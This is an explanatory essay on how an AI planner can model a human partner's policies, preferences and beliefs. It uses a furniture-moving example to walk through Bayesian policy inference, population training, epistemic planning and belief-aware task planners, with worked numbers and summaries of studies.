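For the fourth step, let a be Ana's action, b Ben's, and h the number of moves she looks ahead:

E(a, h) = sum over θ of P(θ | history) × sum over b of P(b | history, a, θ) × Q(a, b, h)

Q(a, b, h) = U_Ana(a, b) + the highest E(a′, h − 1) once a and b are part of the history

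Nothing is added after the last move. In the original version both agents move at once, so b can't depend on a, but here Ben sees Ana's move before making his own. The original also allows for actions with uncertain results and for discounting later payoffs.

Suppose Ana initially thinks three policies are equally likely. She starts on a desk without having done anything for Ben, and he doesn't join her. Then she helps him take down a mirror and starts on a chest of drawers, and this time he joins her.

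| Ben's policy | Joins if Ana has just helped him | Joins otherwise | Probability of what he did | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Willing | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 | 0.1 |
| Returns favours | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72 | 0.8 |
| Sticks to boxes | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 | 0.1 |

If Ana starts carrying the table now, Ben joins with probability 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.26, so carrying is worth 2.6 to her. Packing is worth 6, and helping him wrap his pictures is worth 5. She therefore packs if she looks only one move ahead. Looking two moves ahead, she sees that wrapping pictures first would raise the probability that he joins her to 0.82. Wrapping pictures and then carrying the table is worth 5 + 8.2, or 13.2, compared with 12 for packing twice, so she should help him first.

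The imagined futures include the beliefs Ana would have by then, so HBA's estimate of an action's value also includes the benefit of what it would reveal about Ben. The amount of computation grows exponentially with the number of moves the agent looks ahead, so in larger problems researchers examine only a random sample of possible futures.

Albrecht and Ramamoorthy tested HBA on visitors to a public science exhibition, who played repeated games of the Prisoner's Dilemma and Rock-Paper-Scissors. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, HBA got people to cooperate with it. It did as well as the alternative algorithms, and the two players together did significantly better than when people played against those algorithms. In Rock-Paper-Scissors, it gave more weight to recent moves to detect when someone changed strategy, and it won significantly more often than the people or an alternative algorithm.

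### When the predictions come out right

*Belief and Truth in Hypothesised Behaviours* (Albrecht, Crandall and Ramamoorthy, 2015) extends a theorem by Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer to show when HBA's predictions can be trusted. Suppose that Ben keeps the same policy throughout, that Ana is considering that policy, and that she gives every policy she considers a prior probability above 0. Then her predictions eventually become as accurate as anyone could want, and so do her estimates of the payoffs from the course of action she is following.

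Ana may still never find out which policy Ben has. In an example adapted from one of theirs, there are two possible versions of Ben, and both help Ana as long as she helps them. If she ever refuses, one version stops helping for good with probability 0.1, and the other with probability 0.5. If she refuses once and he stops for good, the second version is now five times as likely as the first. She will never learn more about which one he is, because both behave identically from then on, but she can still predict his behaviour perfectly. If she never refuses, she learns nothing about how he would respond, and her estimate of how much she would lose by refusing may stay wrong indefinitely.

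The theorem fails if Ben changes policy. Suppose he tosses a coin each time to decide between "always join" and "never join". Once he has both joined and refused, Ana has ruled out both policies. Albrecht and colleagues consider adding each policy's probabilities for the observed actions instead of multiplying them. In this case, adding correctly gives each policy a probability of one half.

But adding can fail where multiplying works. Suppose Ben always joins, and Ana's other hypothesis is that he joins half the time. Multiplying makes her ever more certain of the truth. Adding leaves her only two thirds sure of it, so she keeps putting the chance that he will join at 83 per cent. Albrecht and colleagues prove that adding works if the policies eventually stop choosing the same actions and stop choosing at random. Someone designing an agent for Ana therefore has to decide in advance whether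 Ben is likely to switch policies.

The prior can have lasting effects even when the true policy is in the set. Albrecht and colleagues tested HBA on 78 repeated games with two options for each player. HBA had ten candidate policies, including the partner's true one, and often identified it within three to five rounds. The prior still affected HBA's payoffs long afterwards, because its opening moves had influenced how the partner behaved. Planning further ahead reduced this effect in some games and increased it in others.

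The study compared ten ways of setting the prior. Giving more weight to policies that would be good for HBA consistently raised HBA's payoffs, and giving more weight to policies that would be good for the partner raised the partner's payoffs and the total. Neither prior changed the partner's actual policy. If Ana and Ben will be moving furniture all week, she has some reason to start by assuming that he is helpful, since she can correct a mistake quickly. If they have only one table to move, the same assumption may leave her waiting for help that doesn't come.

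### When the true policy is missing

Ana's plan can work even if Ben's real policy is not on her list. Suppose they have to meet on the same staircase, and Ben alternates between the front and back stairs, starting with the front. Ana considers two policies: that he always uses the back stairs, and that he repeats the pattern front, back, back. Each is wrong about half the time, but both correctly predict the back stairs on the second attempt, so Ana and Ben meet by then at the latest.

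Now suppose her only hypothesis is that he starts at the back and alternates. She will go to the wrong staircase every time, always expecting to find him there. Albrecht and colleagues call a set of policies critical if, as here, it can lead the agent to keep repeating actions that the agent wrongly expects to finish the task, even though other actions would.

They compare HBA with an ideal version that always knows the partner's true policy. If the set is not critical, and HBA only picks actions that could lead to success, HBA has some chance of finishing the task whenever the ideal version does. Under a stricter condition, that the two versions move between equivalent situations with the same probabilities, HBA is exactly as likely as the ideal version to finish within any given time. A designer can check this condition with existing software, but only against policies the designer already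 knows. For an unfamiliar partner, the practical remedy is to include a model in the set that learns from the partner's behaviour during the task, as it would soon learn Ben's pattern on the stairs.

Ana can't tell from her posterior that the true policy is missing, because it only shows how probable each policy on her list is relative to the others. Suppose she considers just two policies, that Ben joins 90 per cent of the time and that he joins 80 per cent of the time, and he then refuses ten times in a row. Bayes' rule makes her 99.9 per cent sure of the 80 per cent policy, even though someone with that policy would refuse ten times in a row only about once in ten million tries.

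Albrecht and colleagues therefore add a statistical test. The agent uses a policy to simulate what the partner might have done, then scores the simulated and real actions by how well they fit the policy. It rejects the policy if the real actions' score would be too unusual for a partner following that policy. An agent that keeps rejecting every policy on its list could think of new ones or fall back on a safe default, which for Ana would be packing.

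### Predicting a driver with and without preferences

A designer can also train a neural network to predict what people will do from records of what they did. *On the Utility of Model Learning in HRI* (human–robot interaction) by Swamy, Schulz and colleagues (2019) compared this with modelling a person's preferences in a simple driving task. A robot car started in the middle lane, just ahead of a human driver in the middle or left lane. Two trucks blocked the middle and right lanes further on. The robot did best if it merged into the left lane in front of the driver, who would slow down to make room.

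The driver was a program that chose the movements with the highest total score. Moving forward raised the score, while getting close to other cars or lane edges, leaving the road, and accelerating or turning sharply lowered it. The preference model assumed that the driver chose this way, based on these factors, and had to learn only how much each factor mattered. The neural network predicted the driver's movements from the robot's plan and both cars' recent movements, without assuming that the driver wanted anything. Both models started with data from the driver alone on the road.

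With the preference model, the robot merged in front of the driver from the start, because the model already implied that a driver who dislikes being close to other cars will make room for one. The robot improved further with data from drives in which it had only kept a constant speed nearby. With the network, it never learned to merge from the same data. Letting the robot drive with the network's predictions and learn from the results didn't help either. The network predicted that the driver wouldn't yield, so the robot waited for the driver to pass and never saw the driver yield. Ana could get stuck in the same way if she never starts on anything heavy because she has never seen Ben help.

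The robot that used the network did about as well as the other robot only when Swamy and colleagues gave it examples of the best possible merges. Even then, it needed roughly ten times as much data. A robot that learned by trial and error, with no model of the driver, needed several orders of magnitude more data and still did much worse.

This comparison gave the preference model an advantage, since its assumptions about the driver were exactly right. Swamy and colleagues then tested drivers who violated those assumptions. One had blind spots, one planned only a single step ahead, one swerved away at the slightest sign that the robot was coming over, and one wanted to stay in front of the robot. The preference model generally did better at first. With enough data, the network caught up in most cases but never overtook the preference model.

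This was partly luck. The preference model wrongly predicted that the driver who wanted to stay in front would slow down, so the robot merged. Merging turned out to be better in the long run, although the robot could not plan that far ahead. In general, Swamy and colleagues expect a network with enough of the right data to do better than a preference model with wrong assumptions. In their earlier task, the robot came up behind a driver to get them to move over, and most wrong predictions still led to the right plan. They designed the merging task so that predicting the robot's influence on the driver would matter more.

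### Training with many different partners

HBA does its planning while it is with the partner. A designer can do most of that work in advance by training the agent with many different partners, so that it learns a way of acting that does well on average:

J(agent) = average, over partners drawn from the population, of the agent's expected total reward with that partner

The population serves as a prior over policies. If half of the partners are clumsy, the agent learns to act as though a new partner has a 50 per cent chance of being clumsy. For example, the population might contain equal numbers of the three Bens in the table above. If the agent had to make a single choice without having helped Ben first, Ben would join 40 per cent of the time, so the agent would learn to pack. An agent that remembers its partner's past actions can also learn to adjust its choices, much as Ana does with Bayes'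 rule, but without calculating a posterior.

Carroll and colleagues trained agents with a model of human play in Overcooked. Ahmad, Nakisa and Rastgoo (2026), in *Adaptive Human–AI Coordination via Hierarchical Action Disentanglement*, instead trained theirs with 16 artificial partners that differed in style and skill. Some were copies of partners saved early in training, before they had become competent. The agent has two levels. The upper level observes the partner and picks one of five or six "skills", and the lower level carries out the actions. Training includes an extra reward for making the skills differ, because otherwise they tend to merge into a single all-purpose routine.

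Ahmad and colleagues tested this agent with 24 people recruited online. Each person played with this agent and with one from an earlier method, Hierarchical Population Training (HiPT), in random order.

| Kitchen | HiPT with people | New agent with people | HiPT with imitation program | New agent with imitation program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 80 | 118 | 93 | 149 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 136 | 198 | 66 | 124 |
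| Coordination Ring | 46 | 60 | 78 | 97 |
| Counter Circuit | 40 | 63 | 35 | 44 |
| Forced Coordination | 20 | 35 | 25 | 35 |

By these averages, the improvement with people is 30 to 75 per cent, though the paper's text gives 22 to 47 per cent. The study supports the idea of making the skills distinct. It can't show how much the variety of partners helped, because both agents trained with the same population.

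The last two columns show scores with a program trained to imitate people, which researchers often use as a cheap substitute for human testers. These scores correctly showed which agent was better with people in every kitchen, but not how well either would do. Both agents scored far higher with people than with the program in one kitchen, and far lower in another.

In *Cognitively Constrained Partners for Zero-Shot Coordination in Real-Time Partitioned Control*, Simmons, De Ath and Everson (2026) train agents with partners that all have the same goal and differ only in their limitations. In their game, two players land a spacecraft together, one controlling the main engine and the other the side thrusters. The training partners take 140 to 190 milliseconds on average to react, must then pause before acting again, and don't detect small changes in speed or tilt. Simmons, De Ath and Everson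 also point out that researchers rarely check whether rankings from simulated tests hold up with people.

Simmons and colleagues compared these partners with 20 people who played alone. On 15 of 22 measures, such as how long they held down a control, the limited partners were closer to the people than the unlimited partners were. Overall, though, the limited partners were about 3.5 times as far from the people as two groups of people were from each other.

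Agents trained with the limited partners scored about the same as agents from the two best rival methods when tested with the same unfamiliar partners. The rivals' scores fell by 35 and 48 points on average when they switched from their training partners to partners generated by a different procedure. The scores of agents trained with limited partners rose by 63, but this comparison overstates their advantage because the limited partners were the hardest for every agent to play with. Simmons and colleagues have planned a study with 100 people to test whether these results hold with human partners.

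### Acting on a correct belief

A good prediction of the partner is useful only if the agent changes its plan in time. Goel and colleagues built BayesBeliefAgent to do this. A language model chooses the agent's next task, such as chopping meat or washing plates, and ordinary code carries it out. Meanwhile, a separate Bayesian module tracks which task the partner is doing.

The module's prior comes from what the partner has done earlier in the game:

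P(task) = (times the partner has completed it + 1) / (total tasks completed + number of possible tasks)

It then multiplies the prior for each task by the probability of the partner's recent moves if the partner were doing that task, going back at most ten steps. BayesBeliefAgent drops what it is doing and asks the language model for a new task only if all of these conditions hold:

- The partner's recent moves had a combined probability below 0.04 under the task that the agent thought the partner was doing.
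- The agent's best guess about that task has stayed the same for three updates, and it gives the guess a probability of at least 0.65.
- The agent is in the middle of a task of its own, and at least six steps have passed since it last interrupted itself.

Suppose Ana is 80 per cent sure that Ben is fetching a trolley, and is clearing the hallway for it. If he makes two moves that someone fetching a trolley would each make with probability 0.3, their combined probability is 0.09, and she should carry on. After a third such move it is 0.027, and she should stop and think again. The agent has to run this test before it updates its beliefs, because afterwards it may have switched to a guess that explains the moves well, and nothing would seem wrong. One weakness of the test is that its result depends on how many moves it covers. Ten moves with a probability of 0.7 each would also trigger it,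 although none of them is surprising.

Goel and colleagues tested the agent in three kitchens with 12 artificial partners that favoured different parts of the job. They compared it with ProAgent, which also uses a language model to plan and to infer its partner's intentions, but doesn't interrupt a task just because the partner has changed course. The last two columns of the table give the belief-action gap.

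| Kitchen | How often both agents identify the partner's task | ProAgent: correct belief, wrong action | BayesBeliefAgent: correct belief, wrong action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open | 78–79% | 41% | 20% |
| Ring | 71% | 38% | 28% |
| Forced Coordination | 60–61% | 47% | 42% |

The two agents were equally good at working out what the partner was doing, so the difference in the Open and Ring kitchens came from how they responded. However, the figures depend on what counts as a wrong action. Goel and colleagues used a fixed list of which tasks go together, whatever the state of the kitchen. Serving a finished burrito while the partner prepares meat is wrong by this list, even though it may be what the team needs.

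Smaller gaps didn't always mean higher scores. In the Open kitchen, BayesBeliefAgent scored 1533 against ProAgent's 732 with one group of partners and 1420 against 549 with another, but 337 against 388 with the third. When Goel and colleagues switched off only the interruptions, the gap clearly widened in five of seven comparisons, but the score clearly fell in just two, both in the Open kitchen. The method gave almost no benefit in Forced Coordination, where the cooks can't manage without each other. BayesBeliefAgent never averaged more than 45 points there, which Goel and colleagues attribute partly to the language model's poor planning.

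Letting the agent interrupt its own plan helped more than telling the language model what the partner was probably doing. With the first group of partners in the Open kitchen, the agent scored 1080 with neither, 1190 with only the information, 1405 with only the interruptions and 1533 with both. It interrupted itself only about twice in a game of 2,400 steps. Agents that reconsidered their plans at regular intervals, after certain events or on the advice of a second language model scored about the same with this group, but they reconsidered between 43 and 169 times. With the partners that gave BayesBeliefAgent trouble in the Open kitchen, reconsidering at regular intervals worked considerably better, scoring 515 points against 337.

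The better of two agents trained specifically for the game beat BayesBeliefAgent in seven of the nine combinations of kitchen and partner group, in one case by only a few points. All the partners were programs, so these results don't show whether people would find it easier to work with an agent that interrupts itself.

### Are preferences worth modelling?

The main advantage of modelling preferences is that they can carry over to situations the planner has never seen. Swamy and colleagues found some evidence for this by training both models only on the original driver and testing them on the altered ones. The preference model generally performed better, but some of the altered drivers were slower, which made merging easier regardless of the model.

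A model of Ben's preferences helps Ana when the options change, for example when someone brings a trolley. If Ben has a bad back, the noisily rational rule with β at 1 predicts that he will join 27 per cent of the time. If the trolley raises the value of joining from 1 to 3, the prediction rises to 73 per cent. Ana couldn't predict that change from a record of how often Ben has helped without a trolley. But she also needs to know how much a trolley is worth to a man with a bad back, and she can't infer that from his preferences for the old options.

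Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that preferences describe people poorly. People don't always have a settled ranking of their options, and often form their preferences on the spot by considering the reasons for and against. Their values may also be impossible to measure on a single scale. Ben may care about his back and about being a good friend without a fixed rate for trading one for the other. If so, the number 1 in Ana's table doesn't describe anything about him, and whether he helps may depend on which consideration comes to mind when she picks up her end.

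This argument is mainly about which goals AI systems should have. A model can be wrong about how people think and still predict their behaviour well enough for planning, although the noisily rational model sometimes predicts too poorly even for that, as it did with Laidlaw and Dragan's Overcooked players. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want models that include more of how people reason, such as their limited time and attention and the values behind their preferences. A network trained only on Ben's movements would include none of that explicitly, so their argument doesn't support predicting behaviour from past records alone.

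Ana can combine these approaches. HBA accepts any policy that gives probabilities for Ben's actions, so her list can include "Ben does what is best for his back, with occasional mistakes", "Ben returns favours" and a model that simply learns his habits. The posterior will give the most weight to whichever predicts him best. While she has seen little of him, or when something like the trolley changes the situation, she will depend more on the policy based on his preferences. After they have moved furniture together for a week, the model of his habits may predict him better, at least when they are moving furniture.

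## What if the doubt is about what the partner believes?

Ana may know exactly what Ben likes and still mispredict what he will do, because he acts on his own beliefs. Suppose Ana empties the tools out of the table's drawers while Ben is outside loading the van. The table is now light, but Ben doesn't know she has emptied it. Helping her lift it is worth 5 to him if it is light and 0 if it is heavy, and doing something else is worth 2. If he thinks the probability that the table is light is 0.8, joining has an expected utility of 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 0 = 4, so he joins. If he thinks the probability is 0.3, joining has an expected utility of only 1.5, so he declines. If Ana used her own belief about the table in place of his, she would expect him to join in both cases.

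She can't tell from a refusal alone whether his preferences or his beliefs caused it. Suppose she is 80 per cent confident that he likes lifting. She also thinks that, whatever his preferences, he is equally likely to assign a probability of 0.8 or 0.3 to the table being light. If he has a bad back, even a light table is worth only 1 to him, so he declines regardless of his beliefs.

| Ben | Probability beforehand | What he does | Probability after a refusal |
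|---|---|---|---|
| Likes lifting, thinks the table is probably light | 0.4 | Joins | 0 |
| Likes lifting, thinks it is probably heavy | 0.4 | Declines | 2/3 |
| Has a bad back, thinks it is probably light | 0.1 | Declines | 1/6 |
| Has a bad back, thinks it is probably heavy | 0.1 | Declines | 1/6 |

After Ben refuses, Ana should think it twice as likely that he likes lifting but wrongly believes the table is heavy as that he has a bad back. His refusal doesn't change the odds she started with, because he would certainly refuse in either case. If she had assumed that Ben knew the table was light, she would now be certain that he has a bad back.

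### The value of a proposition

In the philosopher Richard Jeffrey's theory, people both believe and desire propositions. In *The Logic of Decision*, he treats even acts as propositions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, philosophers commonly identify a proposition with a set of possible worlds, meaning complete ways things could be. "We move the table" is then the set of all worlds in which Ana and Ben move the table, including some where the table is light and others where it is heavy.

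Jeffrey's equation gives the desirability of a proposition p. We divide p into different ways it could be true, p₁, p₂ and so on, so that exactly one of them holds if p is true:

Des(p) = sum over i of Des(pᵢ) × P(pᵢ | p)

The probabilities are the agent's own. A proposition is never better than the best way it could be true, or worse than the worst way. For Ben, the value of "we move the table" is somewhere between 0 and 5, depending on how likely he thinks the table is to be light. Ana can't give it a single number for him without assuming something about his beliefs.

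Because the probabilities are also conditional on p, what Ben would like to happen can differ from what he will do. Suppose he thinks there is a 0.3 probability that the table is light. He is sure that he and Ana could move a light table, but thinks they would have only a one in four chance with a heavy one. Trying and failing is also worth 0 to him. If he learned that they had moved the table, his probability that it was light would rise to 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.25), or 0.63. "We move the table" therefore has a desirability of about 3.2 for him, which is more than the 2 he gets from doing something else. But he can only choose whether to join, and joining is still worth 1.5, so he declines. If Ana predicted that he would help because he would be pleased to see the table moved, she would be wrong.

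In Jeffrey's theory, an act is just a proposition that the agent can make true. An earlier theory by the statistician Leonard Savage separates acts from states of the world, and one of its main principles is plausible only if the probabilities of the states don't depend on the act. That is a problem for a planner like Ana, because whether Ben joins depends on what she does. Jeffrey's equation allows for this dependence.

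Even if Ana knew how Ben ranked every proposition, she might not be able to work out his beliefs. The mathematician Ethan Bolker proved that a desirability function and a probability function can represent preferences that meet certain conditions, but usually more than one pair fits. Two probability functions that fit can even differ on which of two propositions is more likely. Steele and Stefánsson (2025), in *Notes to Decision Theory*, explain that this happens because the theory has infinitely many propositions, and two functions that ranked all of them in the same order would have to be identical. The philosopher James Joyce sees no problem here, since he doesn't think reasonable conditions on a person's preferences should be enough to determine their beliefs. Richard Bradley showed that the probabilities become unique if we add preferences about "if–then" statements and some further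 conditions.

### Goals as sets of propositions

Programs that plan with symbols usually check whether a state satisfies the goal instead of measuring how desirable it is. *A Gentle Introduction to Epistemic Planning* (Bolander, 2017) presents the classic version, a planning language called STRIPS. STRIPS describes a state by listing the propositions that are true in it. Each action has a precondition, which must hold before anyone can perform the action, and an effect, which lists what becomes true or false. The goal is a set of propositions that must be true or false at the end.

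In Bolander's example, a father has to collect his daughter's birthday present from the post office. His goal consists of three propositions: he is at home, he has the present, and the present is wrapped. The program finds a plan that makes all three true, in which he goes to the post office, picks up the present, goes home and wraps it. It treats every state that satisfies the goal as equally good, so it can't represent that Ben would enjoy moving a light table more than a heavy one.

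If the father doesn't know which of two post offices has the present, the program represents his beliefs as the set of states he considers possible. He knows whatever is true in all of them, so he knows that one of the offices has the present but not which one. Ben's beliefs would be a set of two states, one in which the drawers are full and one in which they are empty. This leaves out how likely he finds each, so his belief state is the same whether he gives "the table is light" a probability of 0.8 or 0.3.

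### Inferring beliefs and goals together

Lang (2004), in *A Preference-based Interpretation of Other Agents' Actions*, looks for pairs of beliefs and goals that would make an agent's actions part of a good plan, such as the shortest one that reaches the goal. In one of the examples, which we can picture with two lamps, the same two actions fit opposite goals depending on what the agent believed. Someone checks whether the hall lamp is on, finds that it is, and then flips the switch for the bedroom lamp, which they can't see. If they already knew that the bedroom lamp was off, they must have wanted both lamps on, since otherwise they had no reason to check the hall. But if they knew only that the lamps were either both on or both off, the check told them that the bedroom lamp was on, and they may just have wanted to turn it off.

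Lang assumes that the agent's beliefs may be incomplete but are never false. Persiani and Hellström, in *Inference of the Intentions of Unknown Agents*, give an example in which a false belief best explains someone's behaviour. An AI system that manages a building knows that a door is closed, and sees someone walking towards the door without having fetched the key. If the system assumed that the person knew everything it knows, it would probably misjudge where they were going. It should infer that they think the door is open.

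The probabilistic version extends the inference from noisy choices to beliefs. *Adaptive Social Learning using Theory of Mind* (2025) gives a formula that we can simplify to this:

P(goal, beliefs | actions) is proportional to P(goal) × P(beliefs) × product over the actions of P(action | beliefs at the time, goal)

The last factor comes from applying the noisily rational rule to the situation the agent believes it is in. The full formula also covers how the agent's beliefs change as the world changes. Ana's calculation after Ben's refusal is a simple case of this, in which Ben never makes mistakes.

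An agent's movements can show both what it wants and what it has just learned. *Inferring the Future by Imagining the Past* (2023) describes a study by Baker and colleagues in which a student looking for lunch can see a Korean food truck, but a wall hides the other parking spot. The student walks around the wall, finds a Lebanese truck, and goes back to the Korean one. We can infer that the student's favourite is Mexican food, although there is no Mexican truck, and that the student now knows what is behind the wall. Baker and colleagues' model inferred beliefs and preferences together, and its conclusions closely matched those of human participants. *Grounding Language about Belief in a Bayesian Theory-of-Mind* (2024) reports a similar result from a study in which people watched an agent solve a puzzle with doors and hidden keys. A model that inferred goals, beliefs and plans together fitted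 their judgements much better than models that left out the agent's mental states or its plans.

The number of possible beliefs grows quickly with the number of possible states. *Understanding Epistemic Language with a Language-augmented Bayesian Theory of Mind* (2024) keeps the number of beliefs finite by dividing the probability into equal shares and considering every way of distributing them over the states. With ten shares, there are 11 possible beliefs about two states, but 92,378 about ten states, and the program has to combine each of these with every goal and every state. Someone also has to decide which beliefs and goals to include in the model. *AutoToM* (2025) automates this step by proposing a model for each question and then adjusting it.

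Persiani and Hellström tested their method on nine standard planning domains, with four possible goals for each problem. Their program gives more weight to explanations under which the observed actions waste few steps. After seeing 30 per cent of an agent's actions, it picked the right goal 93 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for guessing. Seeing 70 per cent of the actions raised this only to 94 per cent. The program was less precise about beliefs. On average, the states it reconstructed were still about 0.4 away from the true ones, on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (nothing in common). An observer can often identify an agent's goal without knowing everything the agent believes.

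### Planning the partner's part without prior agreement

Once Ana has a view of what Ben knows, she can plan to change it. Epistemic planning treats knowledge as something that actions affect, like the position of a table. Engesser, Bolander and colleagues (2017), in *Cooperative Epistemic Multi-Agent Planning for Implicit Coordination*, use it to let each agent plan for everyone without first agreeing on a plan. In their example, a woman is lending her flat to a friend while she is on holiday. She could leave the key under the doormat for him to find, but he wouldn't know that it was there. Their program detects the problem like this:

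1. It represents the situation as a set of possible worlds. In one the key is under the mat, and in the other it isn't. The owner can tell these worlds apart and the friend can't. An agent knows a proposition if it is true in every world that the agent can't rule out.
2. It represents an action as one or more events, each with a precondition and an effect. When the friend feels under the mat, he gets the key if it is there and nothing happens if it isn't. An announcement that the key is there has no physical effect, but it is possible only if the key really is there, so it removes the other world for everyone who hears it.
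3. Before each step, it shifts to the perspective of the agent who has to perform that step, and considers every world that this agent can't rule out. The step is acceptable only if the agent knows that it is possible and that the rest of the plan will then work. The program checks the later steps from the perspectives of the agents who perform them.

Without an announcement, the plan fails the third test. Feeling under the mat would get the friend the key, but he doesn't know that. The owner therefore adds a phone call to tell him where it is:

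Owner knows that after (call), friend knows that after (take key), friend has the key

She doesn't have to tell him to take the key or open the door, because he can work that out himself. In the same way, Ana could call out "The drawers are empty" and leave Ben to draw the conclusion.

The partner doesn't have to know its part in advance. In another example, agent A has a letter for agent C but can only pass it to agent B, who doesn't yet know who it is for. Agent A can still plan B's step, because B will see the name on the envelope when the letter arrives.

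Engesser and colleagues assume that the agents share a goal, so the planner may be unsure what its partner knows but not what the partner wants, the reverse of the uncertain-preference model. They also treat each action as the work of a single agent, so Ana would have to split the lift into two actions, with her taking one end and Ben taking the other. The program relies on an agent only if that agent knows the plan will succeed. If Ben gave "the table is light" a probability of 0.8, he would join, but the program would still have Ana tell him about the drawers first.

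The agents may also choose incompatible plans, because nothing determines who acts first. The method rules out actions that would leave no agent able to find a plan to reach the goal, but the agents may keep replanning without ever reaching it. For example, Ana and Ben could keep swapping ends of the table, each trying to fit in with the other.

In one test, agents passed a letter through a network until it reached the right person. When each agent told the next who the letter was for, planning took an average of 0.02 seconds with 10 agents and 5 seconds with 50. When each agent could only check whether the letter was for itself, planning took an average of 0.02 seconds with 10 agents and 39 seconds with 30. The time grew exponentially with the length of the plan. The program needed about two hours for a puzzle in which two players must tell each other their cards in public without revealing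 them to a third player, even though Engesser and colleagues had restricted what the players could say.

### Tracking what a person has seen

Human-aware task planners plan a job that a robot shares with a person whose actions it can't dictate. *Robust Planning for Human-Robot Joint Tasks* (Favier, Shekhar and Alami, 2022) extends one of these planners to track the person's beliefs separately. It divides facts into observable ones, which a person can check by looking, and inferrable ones, which a person learns only by doing or witnessing the action that made them true. If a robot puts sugar in someone's coffee and pushes the cup closer while they aren't paying attention, they will later notice that the cup has moved but not that the coffee has sugar in it. In the flat, the table's position is observable and the contents of its closed drawers are inferrable.

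The planner updates the person's beliefs when the person acts, is present while the robot acts, looks around, or receives a message. At each stage it checks whether the person's false beliefs would change which actions they can take or what those actions would do. If so, it searches for the smallest set of facts that would remove the problem and has the robot tell the person those facts. It ignores other false beliefs.

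Favier and colleagues compared the old and new planners on two simulated tasks, cooking pasta and packing boxes. Each task had 512 starting situations, and in 87.5 per cent of them the person and the robot began with different beliefs. The old planner, which assumed that everyone immediately knew about every action, produced a workable plan 21.8 per cent of the time. It always succeeded when the initial beliefs matched, so it succeeded only about 11 per cent of the time when they differed. In some of the failed plans, the person waited indefinitely for the robot to add salt that was already in the pot.

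The new planner always found a workable plan, and 62 per cent of its plans included a message. In at least a quarter of its plans, therefore, the person and the robot began with different beliefs but no message was needed, either because the person would see the truth for themselves or because the difference didn't matter. No people took part, so the 100 per cent success rate shows only that the plans worked under the planner's own model of human beliefs. In that model, the person is always certain of what they believe and the robot is always right.

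Shekhar, Favier and Alami (2024), in *An Epistemic Human-Aware Task Planner which Anticipates Human Beliefs and Decisions*, added the person's uncertainty about what the robot has done. In their example, a person and a robot have to sort cubes into two boxes so that all the cubes from one table go into the same box. While the person is at the other table fetching a white cube, the robot puts a red one into the first box. The planner keeps a list of everything the person might think the robot has done. When the person returns and sees that the red cube is neither on the table nor in the robot's hand, the planner narrows the list to two possibilities, that the robot put the cube in the first box or that it put it in the second.

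If the boxes are transparent, the person can see which one holds the red cube. If they are opaque, the robot can tell the person that the second box is empty or wait for them to ask. If there is also a yellow cube from the robot's table, the robot can hold it until the person returns and then put it into the first box while they watch. The person can then work out where the red cube is, because the two cubes belong together. Similarly, Ana could leave the last drawer until Ben returned, so that he would see her empty it.

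This planner also has to consider what the person expects of the robot, so its model of the person is nested. Most of the computation comes from the time they spend apart. If the robot has m options at each step and can take up to K actions while the person is away, computation grows roughly in proportion to m^K times the number of options the person has. With three options, there are 9 possible sequences of two actions and 81 of four. The table shows how long the planner took.

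| Cubes | Most actions the robot can take alone | Transparent boxes | Opaque boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 9 seconds | 14 seconds |
| 3 | 2 | 10 minutes | 16 minutes |
| 3 | 4 | 2.8 hours | 3.5 hours |

The robot can do this computation before the task begins, but it takes hours for three cubes, which would rule out planning a whole house move this way. Shekhar and colleagues intend the method for short face-to-face interactions and have not reported testing it with people.

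### When to correct a false belief

The 2022 planner corrects any false belief that would change what the person can do, without checking whether the mistake would cause harm. The robot in *MindHelper* (2026) stays silent about a false belief until it stops the person from making progress, and then does the least that will help. For example, when David can't find an apple because he is wrong about where it is, the robot takes it out of the refrigerator and gives it to him. Waiting avoids unnecessary interruptions, but the person may waste time before the robot helps. If Ana mentioned the drawers only after Ben had declined, she would have stood at the table for nothing.

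*GOMA* (2024) plans speech together with physical actions, so the robot can choose between changing the world and changing what the person believes about it. Two people in the same room can see different things, so *Integrating Field of View in Human-Aware Collaborative Planning* (2025) includes the person's field of view in the planning. *Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics* (2026) considers cases where a user and a robot disagree about the state of the world.

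Favier, Shekhar and Alami assume in their planners that the person wants to finish the job, so such a planner would predict that Ben will join as soon as he knows the drawers are empty. Ana also has to allow for the possibility that he has a bad back. After one refusal, there is a two-thirds chance that he likes lifting and was wrong about the table. If she tells him about the drawers and he believes her, carrying is worth about 6.7 to her and packing 6, so she should try again. If she had begun only 70 per cent confident that he likes lifting, the chance would be 0.54 and she should pack. If he still declines once he knows the drawers are empty, the weight of the tools can't be the reason, and she should conclude that he has a bad back.

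## What changes when the partner is also modelling the planner?

Ben may be trying to predict Ana too. If they choose at the same time and both know that he likes lifting, she should go to the table only if he is at least 60 per cent likely to go, and he should go only if she is at least 40 per cent likely to. Her prediction of him therefore depends on what he expects her to do, which depends on what he thinks she expects him to do, and so on.

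The economist Thomas Schelling described the same regress with a couple who lose each other in a department store. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001) quotes his point that neither spouse can simply predict where the other will go, because each will go wherever they predict the other will go. They may still meet if both love cappuccino and both know this about each other, since each can then expect the other to head for the coffee bar.

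If Ben sees Ana's move before choosing his own, she only needs to know what he prefers and that he will act on it. With more moves, she would need to know more. In the Centipede game, Ana and Ben take turns either ending the game or letting it continue, and Ana goes first. If both always continued, each would get 3. But whoever has the last move would do better to end the game, so the other player should end it one move earlier. The same reasoning applies to every earlier move, so Ana ends the game at once and each gets 1. With four moves, Ana can reason this way only if she knows that Ben knows she is rational, and that Ben knows she knows he is rational.

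### Common knowledge

A proposition is mutual knowledge if everyone in a group knows it. It is common knowledge if everyone also knows that everyone knows it, knows that everyone knows that, and so on without end. If all the students in a class have heard privately that the teacher will be late, each may think nobody else knows. Once one of them says it aloud in front of the others, it becomes common knowledge.

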